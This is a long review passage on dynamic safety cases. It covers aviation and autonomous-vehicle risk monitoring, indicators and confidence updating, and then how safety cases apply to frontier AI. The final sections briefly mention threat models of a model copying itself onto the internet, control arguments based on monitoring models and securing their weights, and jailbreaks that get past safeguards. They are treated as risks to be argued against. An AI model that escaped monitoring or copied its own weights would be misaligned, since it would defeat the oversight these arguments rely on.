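| Threat | An event that can start the chain | The controller steers off course, or the centreline markings are not visible |
| Prevention barrier | A safeguard between a threat and the hazard | The handover from the neural network to a backup |
| Hazard, or "top event" | The dangerous situation | The aircraft is further from the centreline than allowed |
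| Recovery barrier | A safeguard between the hazard and the harm | Emergency braking |
| Consequence | The harm | The aircraft leaves the side of the runway |

The example has three more prevention barriers: runtime monitoring, redundancy and a backup controller. Each barrier has an "integrity", the probability that it does its job in the stated conditions. A barrier can also have its own bow tie, and the group calls the connected diagrams a safety architecture.

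Engineers can use probabilities for the threats and barriers to estimate the probability of harm. Denney and Pai assume that the markings are not visible in 5% of operations and that the handover works 75% of the time, so in 1.25% of operations the markings are not visible and the handover fails. Their estimate for leaving the runway is 1.6 per 100,000 operations, so the other barriers have to stop all but about one in 800 of those 1.25% of cases.

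The bow tie links the handover's reliability to the level of risk. A GSN argument can show that the top claim depends on the handover, but not how much the risk would rise if the handover became less reliable.

### Measures, metrics and indicators

The group uses three terms for the data that feed into the calculation. A measure is something directly observable, such as the aircraft's position. A metric is a value calculated from measures, such as the number of failed handovers. An indicator is a metric with a threshold and a period, such as the limit of two failed handovers in ten.

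In their 2023 slides, Denney and colleagues apply metrics at several levels to an aircraft that uses a camera to land. One metric counts short landings per 10,000 landings, and another counts altitude violations in 10-second intervals during the descent. At the lowest level, engineers check how closely the boxes that a neural network draws around objects in test images match the correct ones. The lower-level metrics can reveal a problem long before data on 10,000 landings is available.

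The limit of two failures in ten comes from 32 flight tests of the handover, of which eight failed, a success rate of 75%. Denney and Pai add one standard deviation as a margin, which raises the target to about 82.5%, and conclude that eight successes in ten are enough. But eight in ten is 80%, so meeting their target would require nine.

The larger problem is that ten operations are too few. Even if a handover still works exactly 75% of the time, there is about a 47% chance that it will fail more than twice in ten attempts and the indicator will raise a false alarm. A longer period would give fewer false alarms, but the airline would wait longer for the result.

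The indicators also have to match the argument. Denney and Pai sketch a formal test of this that uses two functions. F extracts the indicators from an argument, and G builds a skeleton argument from a set of indicators. Applying G and then F should return the same indicators. Applying F and then G should return an argument no more detailed than the original, because a full argument also contains reasoning that nobody can measure. Passing the test doesn't mean the indicators are good ones, and the test doesn't yet cover changes to the safety architecture, such as replacing a barrier.

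### Updating the reliability of the handover

After the airline delays the handover, it fails in four of the next ten operations. Denney and Pai use Bayesian updating to combine this with the earlier tests. They describe the handover's reliability with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is. For *s* successes and *f* failures,

mean = s / (s + f)

variance = sf / [(s + f)² (s + f + 1)]

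The flight tests give Beta(24, 8), with a mean of 0.75 and a variance of about 0.0057. Engineers update the distribution by adding the new results to the old ones. Six more successes and four more failures give Beta(30, 12), with a mean of about 0.714 and a variance of about 0.0047.

The estimate falls by less than four percentage points because the 32 flight tests outweigh the ten operations. But the tests measured the old setting, and the airline has since changed the handover. In the ten operations alone, the success rate is only 60%. If nothing had changed, the small drop in the estimate would be sensible, since a handover with 75% reliability fails at least four times in ten about 22% of the time.

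Denney and Pai say their model is a reasonable starting point if the tests represented actual operations. The later handover undermines this condition, so the 71.4% figure may be too optimistic. Engineers who know a barrier has changed should probably give the old tests less weight.

### The risk ratio

Denney and Pai also update the estimate of how often the markings are not visible. They reason that the handover must have been needed at least four times, because it failed four times. Their earlier estimate was equivalent to 10 cases in 200 operations, or 5%. Adding four cases in ten operations gives 14 in 210, or about 6.7%.

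With both changes, the estimated chance of leaving the runway rises from about 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations. The risk ratio is the current estimate divided by the approved baseline:

2.386 / 1.5998 ≈ 1.49

The risk is therefore about 49% higher than at approval. A red flag on the handover claim would have shown only that the handover had failed more often than the limit allowed.

The ratio is also more sensitive than the risk categories common in aviation. The FAA's *ATO SMS Manual* (2022), which covers US air traffic services, grades severity from 5 (minimal) to 1 (catastrophic). Severity 4, "minor", can include minor injuries to up to 10% of the people on board. In the taxiing example the approved category is 4D, where D is the second-lowest of five levels of likelihood. The risk is still in 4D after the first change, which Denney and Pai say suggests that the later handover may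 be acceptably safe, but the ratio shows that the risk is rising. They propose calculating the ratio repeatedly and fitting a line to the results, so that managers can see how quickly the system is drifting.

In a second change, the airline allows the aircraft to stray further from the centreline and applies the emergency brake later. The brake's integrity falls to about 96%, and the estimated risk rises to 24 per 100,000.

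| | Chance of leaving the runway, per 100,000 operations | Risk category | Ratio to the approved baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 1.60 | 4D (low) | 1 |
| Later handover | 2.39 | 4D (low) | 1.49 |
| Later handover and later braking | 24 | 4C (medium) | 15 |

Denney and Pai give the last ratio as about 10, but they compare the new risk with the risk after the first change. Under their definition, they should compare it with the approved baseline, which gives 15. Either way, the risk is now above the approved level, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

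If the tenfold increase comes entirely from the brake, the brake's failure rate has risen from about 0.4% to 4%. The handover's failure rate has risen only from 25% to about 29%. An engineer who looked only at the barriers with the lowest success rates would focus on the handover and miss the more serious change in the brake.

Keeping the baseline fixed is important. Under a simpler rule in Denney and colleagues' 2023 slides, engineers recalculate the threshold whenever an event happens more often than expected. Suppose the markings were not visible in 10 of 200 earlier operations, so the threshold for the next 100 is five. If engineers then count nine cases, the estimate rises to 19 in 300 and the next threshold becomes six. Six cases would no longer trigger an update, although they would have at approval. Engineers also use the new estimate to update the overall risk, so that figure reflects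 the increase, but an airline that watched only the thresholds could gradually get used to worse conditions.

### Checking the example

Denney and Pai's sample target is one excursion per million taxi operations. Their baseline of 1.6 per 100,000 is 16 times that. They also derive a target for these particular conditions. If 10% of operations take place in them, the target is one excursion per 100,000 of those operations. The baseline exceeds that target too, and the target leaves no allowance for excursions in the other 90% of operations.

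Denney and Pai avoid the conflict in their example by assuming that category 4D is the approved baseline and meets the target. They base their claim that the second change violates the target on the move from 4D to 4C, not on the figure of one in a million. This doesn't affect the ratios, but engineers who copied the method would need to make sure that their baseline met the target.

The ratio of 1.49 also has two causes. If the risk is roughly proportional to both how often the markings are not visible and how often the handover fails, the markings account for an increase of about 33% and the handover for about 14%. Together they give a ratio of 1.52, close to the published figure. Most of the increase therefore comes from a higher estimate of how often an environmental problem, markings that are not visible, occurs, although Denney and Pai attribute the ratio to the change in the handover.

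The two updates also count different events. For the handover, Denney and Pai treat all ten operations as tests, with six successes and four failures. For the markings, they assume that the problem occurred only four times. If all ten operations required a handover because the markings were not visible, the ratio would be about 2.2. If only four did and all four handovers failed, it would be about 1.8.

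This happens because they calculate successes by subtracting failures from the total number of operations. An operation would count as a success even if the markings were clear and nobody needed the backup. If 5% of operations needed the handover, an airline would have to run about 200 to see ten real tests of it. A fleet could collect that many, but the airline would have to record when the handover was needed as well as when it failed.

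### Limits of the numbers

Denney and Pai present all these figures as illustrations. The figures cover one set of operating conditions. A calculation for the whole system would have to combine many such scenarios, which Denney and Pai leave to future work.

The updating method also assumes that the trials are independent and that the success rate is constant. Denney and Pai say that engineers need to recheck both assumptions as data accumulate. For example, four failures on the same wet evening might all come from one reflection on the runway. They would then be weaker evidence about other evenings than four unrelated failures would be.

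The group's software uses only the average of each distribution. After the ten operations, the handover's failure rate is about 29% on average, but anything from roughly 18% to 40% is plausible. A manager who sees only the final figure of 2.39 per 100,000 can't tell how uncertain it is. Denney and Pai plan to carry the uncertainty through the whole calculation.

They also acknowledge doubts about whether anyone can credibly estimate the probability of such rare events, and they consider the risk ratio a partial answer. If the emergency brake had always failed ten times as often as the engineers assumed, both the old and the new risk would be ten times higher, and the ratio would still be 1.49. But a ratio can't show whether the original risk was acceptable.

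### The AdvoCATE tool

The group has built parts of this method into its Assurance Case Automation Toolset, or AdvoCATE. According to NASA, Denney and Pai developed the tool partly because writing safety cases by hand took so much work. It connects hazard analyses, requirements, arguments, safety architectures and evidence, so engineers can trace how one affects another. By 2020, companies in aerospace, self-driving cars, medical devices and cybersecurity had requested it, and the group had briefed the FAA and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

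At that time, Denney and Pai still wanted a way to update a safety case with operational data. The preliminary version they described in 2024 could calculate indicators over several missions and trace them to the relevant claims and barriers. Its dashboard ranked hazards by risk and barriers by integrity.

Requests and briefings don't show whether the tool improves decisions. Denney said in 2020 that the group had no personal experience of evaluating safety cases and needed insight from people with that experience. The 2024 paper reports no trial in which managers used the risk ratio, so it is unclear whether managers would act on a ratio of 1.49 while the risk category was still "low".

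### Setting limits for a neural network

The 2024 paper left open exactly how engineers should divide an overall safety target among the parts of a system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through part of this problem for a different system, which warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks 12 successive camera images for the sign, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six.

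Pai starts from a limit of one failure of the warning function per 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of how failures combine then limits the neural network and its supporting software to two missed signs per 10,000 taxi operations. If the images are independent, the system meets that limit as long as the network misses the sign in no more than about 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which gives about 0.5 missed signs per 10,000 operations.

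But Pai acknowledges that successive images from a moving aircraft are not independent. If dirt on the lens hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. With a 10% miss rate, it would then miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the budget.

Pai therefore uses the calculation only to set requirements, and says that engineers must verify the system with realistic sequences of images. He argues that the assumption of independence is then acceptable, because a system that passes verification will meet the original objective however its errors are distributed. This is true only if engineers test the complete warning function as well as the miss rate for single images. To show with 95% confidence that the function misses no more than two signs in 10,000, they would need to test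 it in about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign and find no misses.

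## 2020 to 2026: What to monitor and how confidence should change

Denney and Pai could calculate the rising risk on their runway because they had a count of the failed handovers. The 2015 proposal did not specify which parts of a safety case engineers should monitor, or how much a bad result should lower their confidence. Denney and Pai answered the second question with Bayesian updating, but a group in Munich has since deliberately departed from that approach.

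### Starting from what could prove the argument wrong

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, use the safety case to decide what to monitor. Engineers often monitor whatever data a system already produces, such as a self-driving car's logs of hard braking and sensor temperatures. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy instead take each element of the safety case and ask what could foreseeably happen in service that would defeat it. Each answer is a "challenge claim", which is hypothetical until the car is on the road. They then ask what evidence would show that the challenge had come true, and design a monitor to look for that evidence.

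Their example is the part of a self-driving car that detects objects. The table gives some of the results, with the challenges simplified.

| Challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector performs worse than required | Missed pedestrians across the fleet per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in tests |
| Conditions differ from those in the tests | Light levels, colours and surfaces in camera images | Images outside the range of the test images |
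| Someone has modified the car since the tests | Reports of changes to the vehicle | Any report of a modification |
| The car runs different detection software | Software version | An unapproved version |
| The camera is out of calibration | Maintenance records | More than six months since calibration |

Some of these monitors are office procedures, such as checking the workshop's change reports. A team that started with the available sensor data might never think of those reports, even though a change they record, such as a new camera, could invalidate most of the tests.

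A trigger starts an assessment but doesn't refute the claim by itself. In the example, the detector comfortably exceeded the safety requirement in tests, so a fleet could exceed the 10% trigger and still meet the requirement. Engineers review every branch of the argument that refers to the trigger. The test evidence may be wrong, one region may have unusual conditions, or someone may have set the trigger badly. The engineers then either restrict the cars, in an extreme case by grounding the fleet, or add a rebuttal to the argument.

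The absence of significant incidents is a possible rebuttal, but a weak one, for the same reason that 30 years of flying was weak evidence that the Nimrod was safe. A better rebuttal, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also suggest, is that other sensors are still making up for the shortfall.

As with the handovers, a short period would cause false alarms. If the tests found 10 misses per 1,000 miles and misses occur independently, chance alone would push about 30% of 1,000-mile periods past the trigger.

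The method still depends on engineers thinking of each challenge first, but a reviewer can at least see which claims have no monitor. Data collected for no particular reason are also worth keeping, because an odd pattern in them may reveal a challenge nobody considered.

### Indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to attach safety performance indicators to their safety cases. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain that each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold, as Denney and Pai's do, and must bear on a claim in the safety case. Smooth cornering is good for passengers, but it's a safety indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. A camera's 1% miss rate isn't an indicator by itself, because whether 1% is good enough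 depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives.

UL 4600 allows a broader range of indicators than is usual in aviation, where indicators measure operations. Engineers can also use defects per thousand lines of code or mistakes per thousand repairs.

UL 4600 requires developers to track leading indicators, such as the number of pedestrians that one sensor misses, as well as lagging ones, such as the number of collisions. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) gives an ethical reason for using leading indicators: no developer should wait for several fatal crashes before correcting a car it suspects is unsafe.

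There is a statistical reason too. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A fleet that drove 50 million kilometres a year and met this budget exactly would still have a 39% chance of at least one incident in a year, so a single incident doesn't show that the claim is false. A year without incidents would prove little either.

Leading indicators produce more data than lagging ones, but engineers have to show that they predict harm. A sensor might start missing twice as many pedestrians without any effect on collisions if a second sensor detects them all. UL 4600 therefore strongly recommends comparing predictions from leading indicators with later results from lagging indicators, and recalibrating.

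*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) examines the reasoning behind these indicators. By definition, if an indicator passes its threshold, the claim it monitors is false. But a claim can also be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, because the indicator doesn't measure every way the claim can fail. Engineers also can't give every claim in a large safety case an indicator, and a warning may come too late for anyone to find the cause and send out a fix.

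Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the indicators are working. One fires when a loss occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator. Another fires when the same indicator reports a new violation before engineers have finished analysing the last one, which suggests they can't keep up. Others detect violations with no identifiable cause, or violations that continue after the fix.

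The second of these could reveal an overloaded safety team well before an accident. The first is a lagging indicator, since it triggers only after a loss. Engineers would learn from it that their set of indicators was inadequate, which is useful afterwards, but they couldn't use it to judge whether a set is adequate when the cars are deployed.

### Safety contracts for failure rates

Engineers often take a component's failure rate from a handbook, implicitly assuming that the part will fail as often in their system as the handbook predicts. In *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat (2018) proposed recording such assumptions in "safety contracts" and comparing them with operational data. A contract states the highest failure rate the safety case can tolerate, the conditions on which that figure is based, and the parts of the argument that depend on it. If the observed rate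 reaches the maximum, software marks the contract as broken, and engineers know which parts of the argument to check first.

Jaradat and Punnekkat work through an example on paper in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*. Automated guided vehicles carry materials around a factory where people also work, and the hazard is that a moving vehicle stops detecting obstacles. Each vehicle has two laser scanners, and both have to fail to cause the hazard, so their contribution to it is negligible. However, any one of three other faults is enough to cause it.

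| Fault | Assumed failures per hour | Probability over one year |
|---|---|---|
| The control system fails | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.35 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The wiring from the battery to the control system fails | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 4.38 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The vehicle stays on a faulty or empty battery | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.63 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total | 8.4 × 10⁻¹² | 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ |

Jaradat and Punnekkat set the limit for the hazard at 10⁻⁷. With the other two faults unchanged, the control system's share can rise to about 2.99 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing this by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the maximum that goes into the contract, 3.41 × 10⁻¹² failures per hour, which is about 8.5 times the assumed rate.

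To decide which components deserve a contract, Jaradat and Punnekkat calculate how many times more likely the hazard would be if a component were certain to fail. The factor is about 13.6 million for the control system and 26 for a scanner, which has a backup. They also calculate how much each component's failure rate can grow before the total exceeds the limit. The wiring's rate can grow the least, only about 60%, so the wiring looks like at least as good a candidate as the control system. Jaradat and Punnekkat leave the final choice to engineers, who may know that one handbook figure is more reliable than another, and simply assume that the control system comes first.

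The example has a mistake in its units. The limit of 10⁻⁷, from the standard IEC 61508, is per hour, but the probability of 7.36 × 10⁻⁸ is per year. The hourly probability is 8.4 × 10⁻¹², roughly 12,000 times lower than the limit. The mistake is on the safe side because it makes the contract far stricter than the standard requires.

Such a contract would be harder to check. Suppose a company runs 1,000 vehicles continuously for ten years, or 87.6 million hours. A single control system failure would give an observed rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 3,000 times the maximum, so in practice the contract would require the control system never to fail. Ten years without a failure would still prove very little, because showing with 90% confidence that the rate is below the maximum would take about 77 million failure-free vehicle-years. The contract can still expose a handbook figure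 that is badly wrong, and it could be much more useful for parts that fail every few years.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A contract is either intact or broken, and most indicators are either within their threshold or past it. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, wanted confidence in a claim to move by degrees. They work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. Subjective logic, which they use, splits an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which always add up to 1. For *r* favourable and *s* unfavourable observations,

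b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. It controls how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence arrives.

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones, so that a car can recognise roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The sum in each denominator is 2,442, which gives

b = 2,334 / 2,442 ≈ 0.956

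d = 106 / 2,442 ≈ 0.043

u = 2 / 2,442 ≈ 0.001

Three detections and no misses would give a belief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4. A plain success rate would be 100%, which wouldn't show that there were only three tests. Herd and Heinemann also add some uncertainty to the cone result by hand, because even 2,440 cones may not represent real roadworks.

During operation, a monitor looks at ten camera frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor puts the ten results into the same formulas, so three violations and seven good frames give a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17 about the indicator. The software then combines this opinion, ω_SPI, with the existing opinion about the claim, ω:

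ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

The ⊕ operator adds the new evidence to the old, much as a Bayesian update adds new counts. The ¬ operator swaps belief and disbelief, so an opinion that the indicator holds becomes an opinion that it doesn't. The ⊠ operator is a "refuting challenger", from earlier work by Herd, Kelly and colleagues on doubts within safety arguments. It moves part of the belief in the claim directly to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. It moves more belief when the evidence of a violation is stronger.

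Herd and Heinemann tried this in a driving simulator. When cones stood partly hidden behind one another, the network missed several, and belief in the indicator dropped, which lowered belief in the claim. Belief then recovered slowly. By the end of the run, the opinion was more certain than at the start but less favourable. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. Some uncertainty remained after a short night-time run because there was too little data.

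Unlike the simulator, a car on a real road has no record of where every cone is, so it can't count the cones it has missed unless another sensor or a person reviewing the recording finds them. Counting missed pedestrians across a fleet would be difficult for the same reason.

The threshold is also too lenient for the claim. The claim rests on a test in which the network missed about 4% of the cones, but a network that missed 40% in every frame would never cause a violation, so belief in its performance would keep rising.

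### Fast penalties or calibrated probabilities

Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayesian updating because they want good results to raise confidence gradually and any violation to lower it at once. The difference can be large. Starting from the test results above, without the extra uncertainty, a Bayesian update for the window with three violations adds seven successes and three failures to more than 2,400 earlier observations. The estimated success rate falls from 95.6% to 95.5%. If the challenger instead moves a share of belief equal to the disbelief in the indicator, here a quarter, belief falls from about 0.95 to 0.72.

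There is a good argument for the bigger drop. The Bayesian calculation assumes that conditions on the road match those in the tests, so many old results can outweigh the first signs that something has changed, as in Denney and Pai's estimate for the delayed handover. An operator deciding whether to slow a car down can't wait for several hundred more failures before the estimate reflects the change.

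However, the result is no longer a probability that anyone can check against how often the detector succeeds. Suppose three frames in a row fail and the next 97 succeed. The share of belief that can move to disbelief is a quarter with windows of ten frames but only about 3% with one window of 100. The network behaved identically in both cases, so the difference comes only from the window size an engineer chose.

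The problem gets worse over long runs. If one frame in every 100 were a violation indefinitely, a Bayesian estimate would settle at 99%. Under the same reading of Herd and Heinemann's rule, each violation would remove about 8% of the belief, while the good frames would add less and less as the total grew. After about 7,500 frames, belief in the claim would be below 0.15 and still falling. A safety manager who read that figure as the chance that the detector works would badly underestimate it.

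The rule can still be useful, and it is probably best understood as an alarm that takes earlier evidence into account. Herd and Heinemann don't offer it as a Bayesian estimate, and they suggest that operators act only when a drop lasts for a set period, which would filter out some brief alarms. But an engineer could instead keep a calibrated estimate and put the caution into the decision, for example by slowing the car after three violations in ten frames whatever the long-term rate. That would respond just as fast, and the estimate could still be used in a risk calculation like Denney and Pai's. However, the claim would no longer have a single figure attached to it that reflects both the tests and the latest alarm.

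Herd also co-wrote *CUBICS*, which keeps the subjective logic and returns to Bayesian updating. It splits the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and updates each one separately. Suppose a detector misses 90 of 9,000 pedestrians in clear weather and 100 of 1,000 in rain. The overall miss rate is only 1.9%, even though the rate in rain is 10%. If the car is only 70% sure that it is raining, a miss counts as 0.7 of a miss for rain and 0.3 for clear weather.

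The CUBICS team tested this on invented data with known answers and on an object detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving footage. The method revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single failure rate hid. It also restores some responsiveness, because new failures in the rain no longer have to outweigh thousands of successes in sunshine. But three conditions with two values each already make eight situations, and some of them will have hardly any data, though the method at least shows this as high uncertainty. It also still assumes that the failure rate within each situation stays roughly constant, so it would be slow to show that a detector was getting worse in every kind of weather.

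### Collaborative robots

Cobots are a sensible place to try a dynamic safety case because they work within reach of people and their safety depends on quantities a machine can measure. Buysse and colleagues use the existing standards for cobots to shape the argument. They then look for indicators that engineers can extract from the safety case and that are also meaningful while the robot is running.

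They consider three safety features: limits on force, limits on speed, and hand-guiding, in which a person moves the arm directly. For each feature, they examine three aspects of being dynamic: whether engineers can monitor the relevant quantity, assess what it means for the claim, and update the argument. Engineers can sometimes do one of these without being able to do the others. For example, a sensor might record the force of every contact between arm and worker without showing whether a contact was a deliberate nudge or a collision.

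Buysse and colleagues offer argument patterns for cobots. They also propose a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real robot, to reduce uncertainty and cover situations the robot has rarely met. Like the runtime models in ENTRUST, the twin would need its own evidence that it matches the real system.

### Use outside simulation

*Safety Case Maintenance*, by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, gives the best count of earlier work. It reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020 and found 26 approaches to keeping a safety case up to date with at least some automation. Engineers in industry still did this by hand. Only two of the 26 approaches could quantify the effect of a change. One was the dynamic safety case, for which the review found no worked example of its use and no software tool. Fifteen approaches identified the parts of the argument that a change affected directly but didn't trace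 the effects any further.

Approaches that updated the case during operation, including ENTRUST, could handle changes to some of a system's settings but not to its hazards or requirements. Cârlan and colleagues found no approach that dealt with a change in assumptions about the operating environment, even though changes in the environment are one of the main reasons for wanting a dynamic safety case.

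Some later work is closer to industry. In *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) worked with the car-parts company Denso on a system that parks a car after the driver has got out. They wrote the safety argument as logical rules and connected it to the testing tools. When someone changes a requirement or retrains the object detector, software identifies the claims that depend on the change and reruns only the tests for those claims. This addresses the effort of updating, which was one reason safety cases stopped changing. However, the system-level tests take place in a simulator, and Sorokin and colleagues describe the experience as preliminary.

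None of these studies reports a fleet in which engineers used an indicator to find a false claim and corrected the safety case before anyone was hurt. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy left evaluating their monitors in operation to future work. Companies may have such results and keep them private, particularly since developers are supposed to collect the data under UL 4600. Three of the four people who developed the meta-indicators worked for companies in the Volkswagen group, so carmakers are evidently thinking about the problem. But Ratiu and colleagues called their work an initial step and wrote that the difficulties of using indicators at scale were not well studied.

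## 2023 to 2025: AI safety researchers take up safety cases

Engineers developed most of these methods for machines with a known job. A cobot lifts parts and a self-driving car carries passengers, so it is fairly clear what would count as a failure. From 2023, companies, governments and researchers began looking for ways to show that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, was safe enough. These models can write software, answer questions about biology and operate other programs. The people who turned to safety cases were mostly worried about catastrophes, such as a model helping terrorists make a biological weapon.

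### Company safety frameworks

Before hosting the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government encouraged AI companies to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Several had started to do so that September. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a policy.

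In these documents, usually called safety frameworks, a company lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and explains how it will test for them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. The framework covers all of the company's frontier models, and the company updates it.

A framework doesn't have to explain why its thresholds are set at the right level. Anthropic, for example, promised to protect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) if the model could survive and copy itself on the internet. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a short argument that would justify this rule. The argument is that a model is probably safe if it can't copy itself, or if the company secures the model's weights and monitors what it does on the company's servers. Once the argument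 is explicit, a reviewer can object that a model unable to copy itself might still help someone make a weapon.

### Four accounts of what a safety case is for

Clymer and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024. They sorted safety arguments into four kinds and compared them to reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), be in jail (control) or be someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or the head of a security service may vouch that the diamond is secure (deference). Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability arguments and move through the others as models became more powerful.

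Later that year, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* how companies and regulators could use safety cases. They distinguished a framework, which applies to a whole company, from a safety case, which applies to one system. A safety case also has to justify the framework by explaining why a model below the framework's thresholds is safe enough.

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, started a research programme on safety cases. *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both mentioned safety cases or something similar in their plans for more capable models. The institute thought nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. It proposed "sketches" instead, in which researchers guess at the details of a future argument so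 that others can look for flaws. Its partners included Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and two AI companies.

Researchers at the institute then wrote about practical uses of safety cases. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* that safety cases can help companies keep the promises in their frameworks. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give examples of such uses in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* The table compares the four accounts.

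| Account | Decision it supports | Period covered | What prompts a new look | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | Whether to deploy, including inside the company | A fixed deployment window | The window ends, or evidence invalidates the case | Auditors investigate and revoke; regulators reassess |
| Buhl and colleagues | Mainly whether to deploy | A stated period, such as two years | A review date, a new jailbreak or a major improvement | The developer updates; reviewers check |
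| AISI | Which research to do first; later, training and deployment | None set | Red teams or other researchers find a flaw | The institute and its partners |
| Buhl, Hilton and colleagues | Day-to-day safety decisions as well as releases | Development and use, with no fixed length | A reviewer rejects it, or an incident occurs | The writer revises; a red team and a decision-maker review |

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. In one example from Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, someone posts a jailbreak on social media, and the company's response team consults the safety case written at release. If the case covered such an attack, the team may find that the existing safeguards are enough. Otherwise it improves them. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues don't say whether anyone then corrects the safety case.

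### The deployment window

Clymer and colleagues define the deployment window as the length of time AI systems operate in the setting the safety case describes. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the window is below an acceptable limit, for example 0.1%. To run the systems for longer, the developer needs a reassessment, much as companies in other industries have to renew their certificates.

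This limits how long the snapshot assumption has to hold. An argument approved for a year has to stay sound for that year, after which somebody must examine it again even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

The length of the window also affects how much risk the limit allows. If a company only just meets the 0.1% limit every time, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 1% with one-year windows and about 11% with one-month windows. Frequent reviews are useful, but a regulator who shortened the window would also have to lower the limit to avoid allowing more risk.

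Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors continuously monitor whether the safety case still holds and, if it doesn't, revoke the certificate without waiting for the window to close. The case might stop holding if users find new jailbreaks, or if a system that keeps learning picks up dangerous knowledge from hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

An inability argument therefore includes the claim that the systems will remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window". Developers can support this claim by retesting the systems after release or by showing a margin of safety, meaning that the systems fail at much easier versions of the dangerous task. Retesting helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model, so the weights have to be secure.

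Revoking a certificate stops the system but does not repair the argument. The developer who wrote the case would presumably have to do that before asking for another certificate. Feakins and colleagues later criticised this literature for concentrating on deployment and neglecting the rest of a system's life.

### Keeping the case current

Buhl and colleagues would have the developer do more work between approvals. The safety case should state how long it is valid, which changes it covers and which would require an update. Their sample case is for a model trained with 10²⁶ calculations. It includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement from better prompts and scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools or work through a task in steps). It also allows for further training with "over 10%" of the original computation, which presumably means up to 10%, or 10²⁵ calculations. Once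 the model has passed these buffers, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

These buffers work like the margins that Kelly and McDermid compared to a car's crumple zone. They are also more informative than an expiry date, because progress can be faster than expected. If a year's worth of improvement arrives in four months, the buffer is used up after four months, but somebody has to measure the improvement to know that.

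After release, the developer should track measurements that bear on particular claims. If one claim is that a safeguard makes the model refuse a certain share of harmful requests, the developer should compare that share with the actual refusal rate. Measuring the actual rate is hard because the developer has to recognise the harmful requests that the model answered. It is similarly hard to count the traffic cones that a car fails to detect.

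Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer update the safety case at regular intervals, in response to triggers, or both. Inside a company, one team could write it, another could review it, and senior managers would make the decision. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers also share safety cases with governments.

This comes close to a dynamic safety case because it links claims to monitored data and names events that should prompt an update. But it has no rules for what to change in the argument when one of those events occurs. Buhl and colleagues say more research is needed on when and how to update a safety case after deployment.

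### Why general-purpose models are harder

The neural network on the self-taxiing aircraft has one task, and engineers can work out what happens if it gets the aircraft's position wrong. But the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know most of the tasks people will give it.

Testers may also miss abilities that a model already has. Users can write better prompts, connect the model to a web browser or build software that lets it check its work and try again, all without changing its weights. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that such additions can dramatically improve performance. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the limit on how much computation an AI agent may use in a test changes its measured capability. A test result therefore depends on the testers' tools and effort as well as the model, so a failure doesn't necessarily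 show that the model can't do the task.

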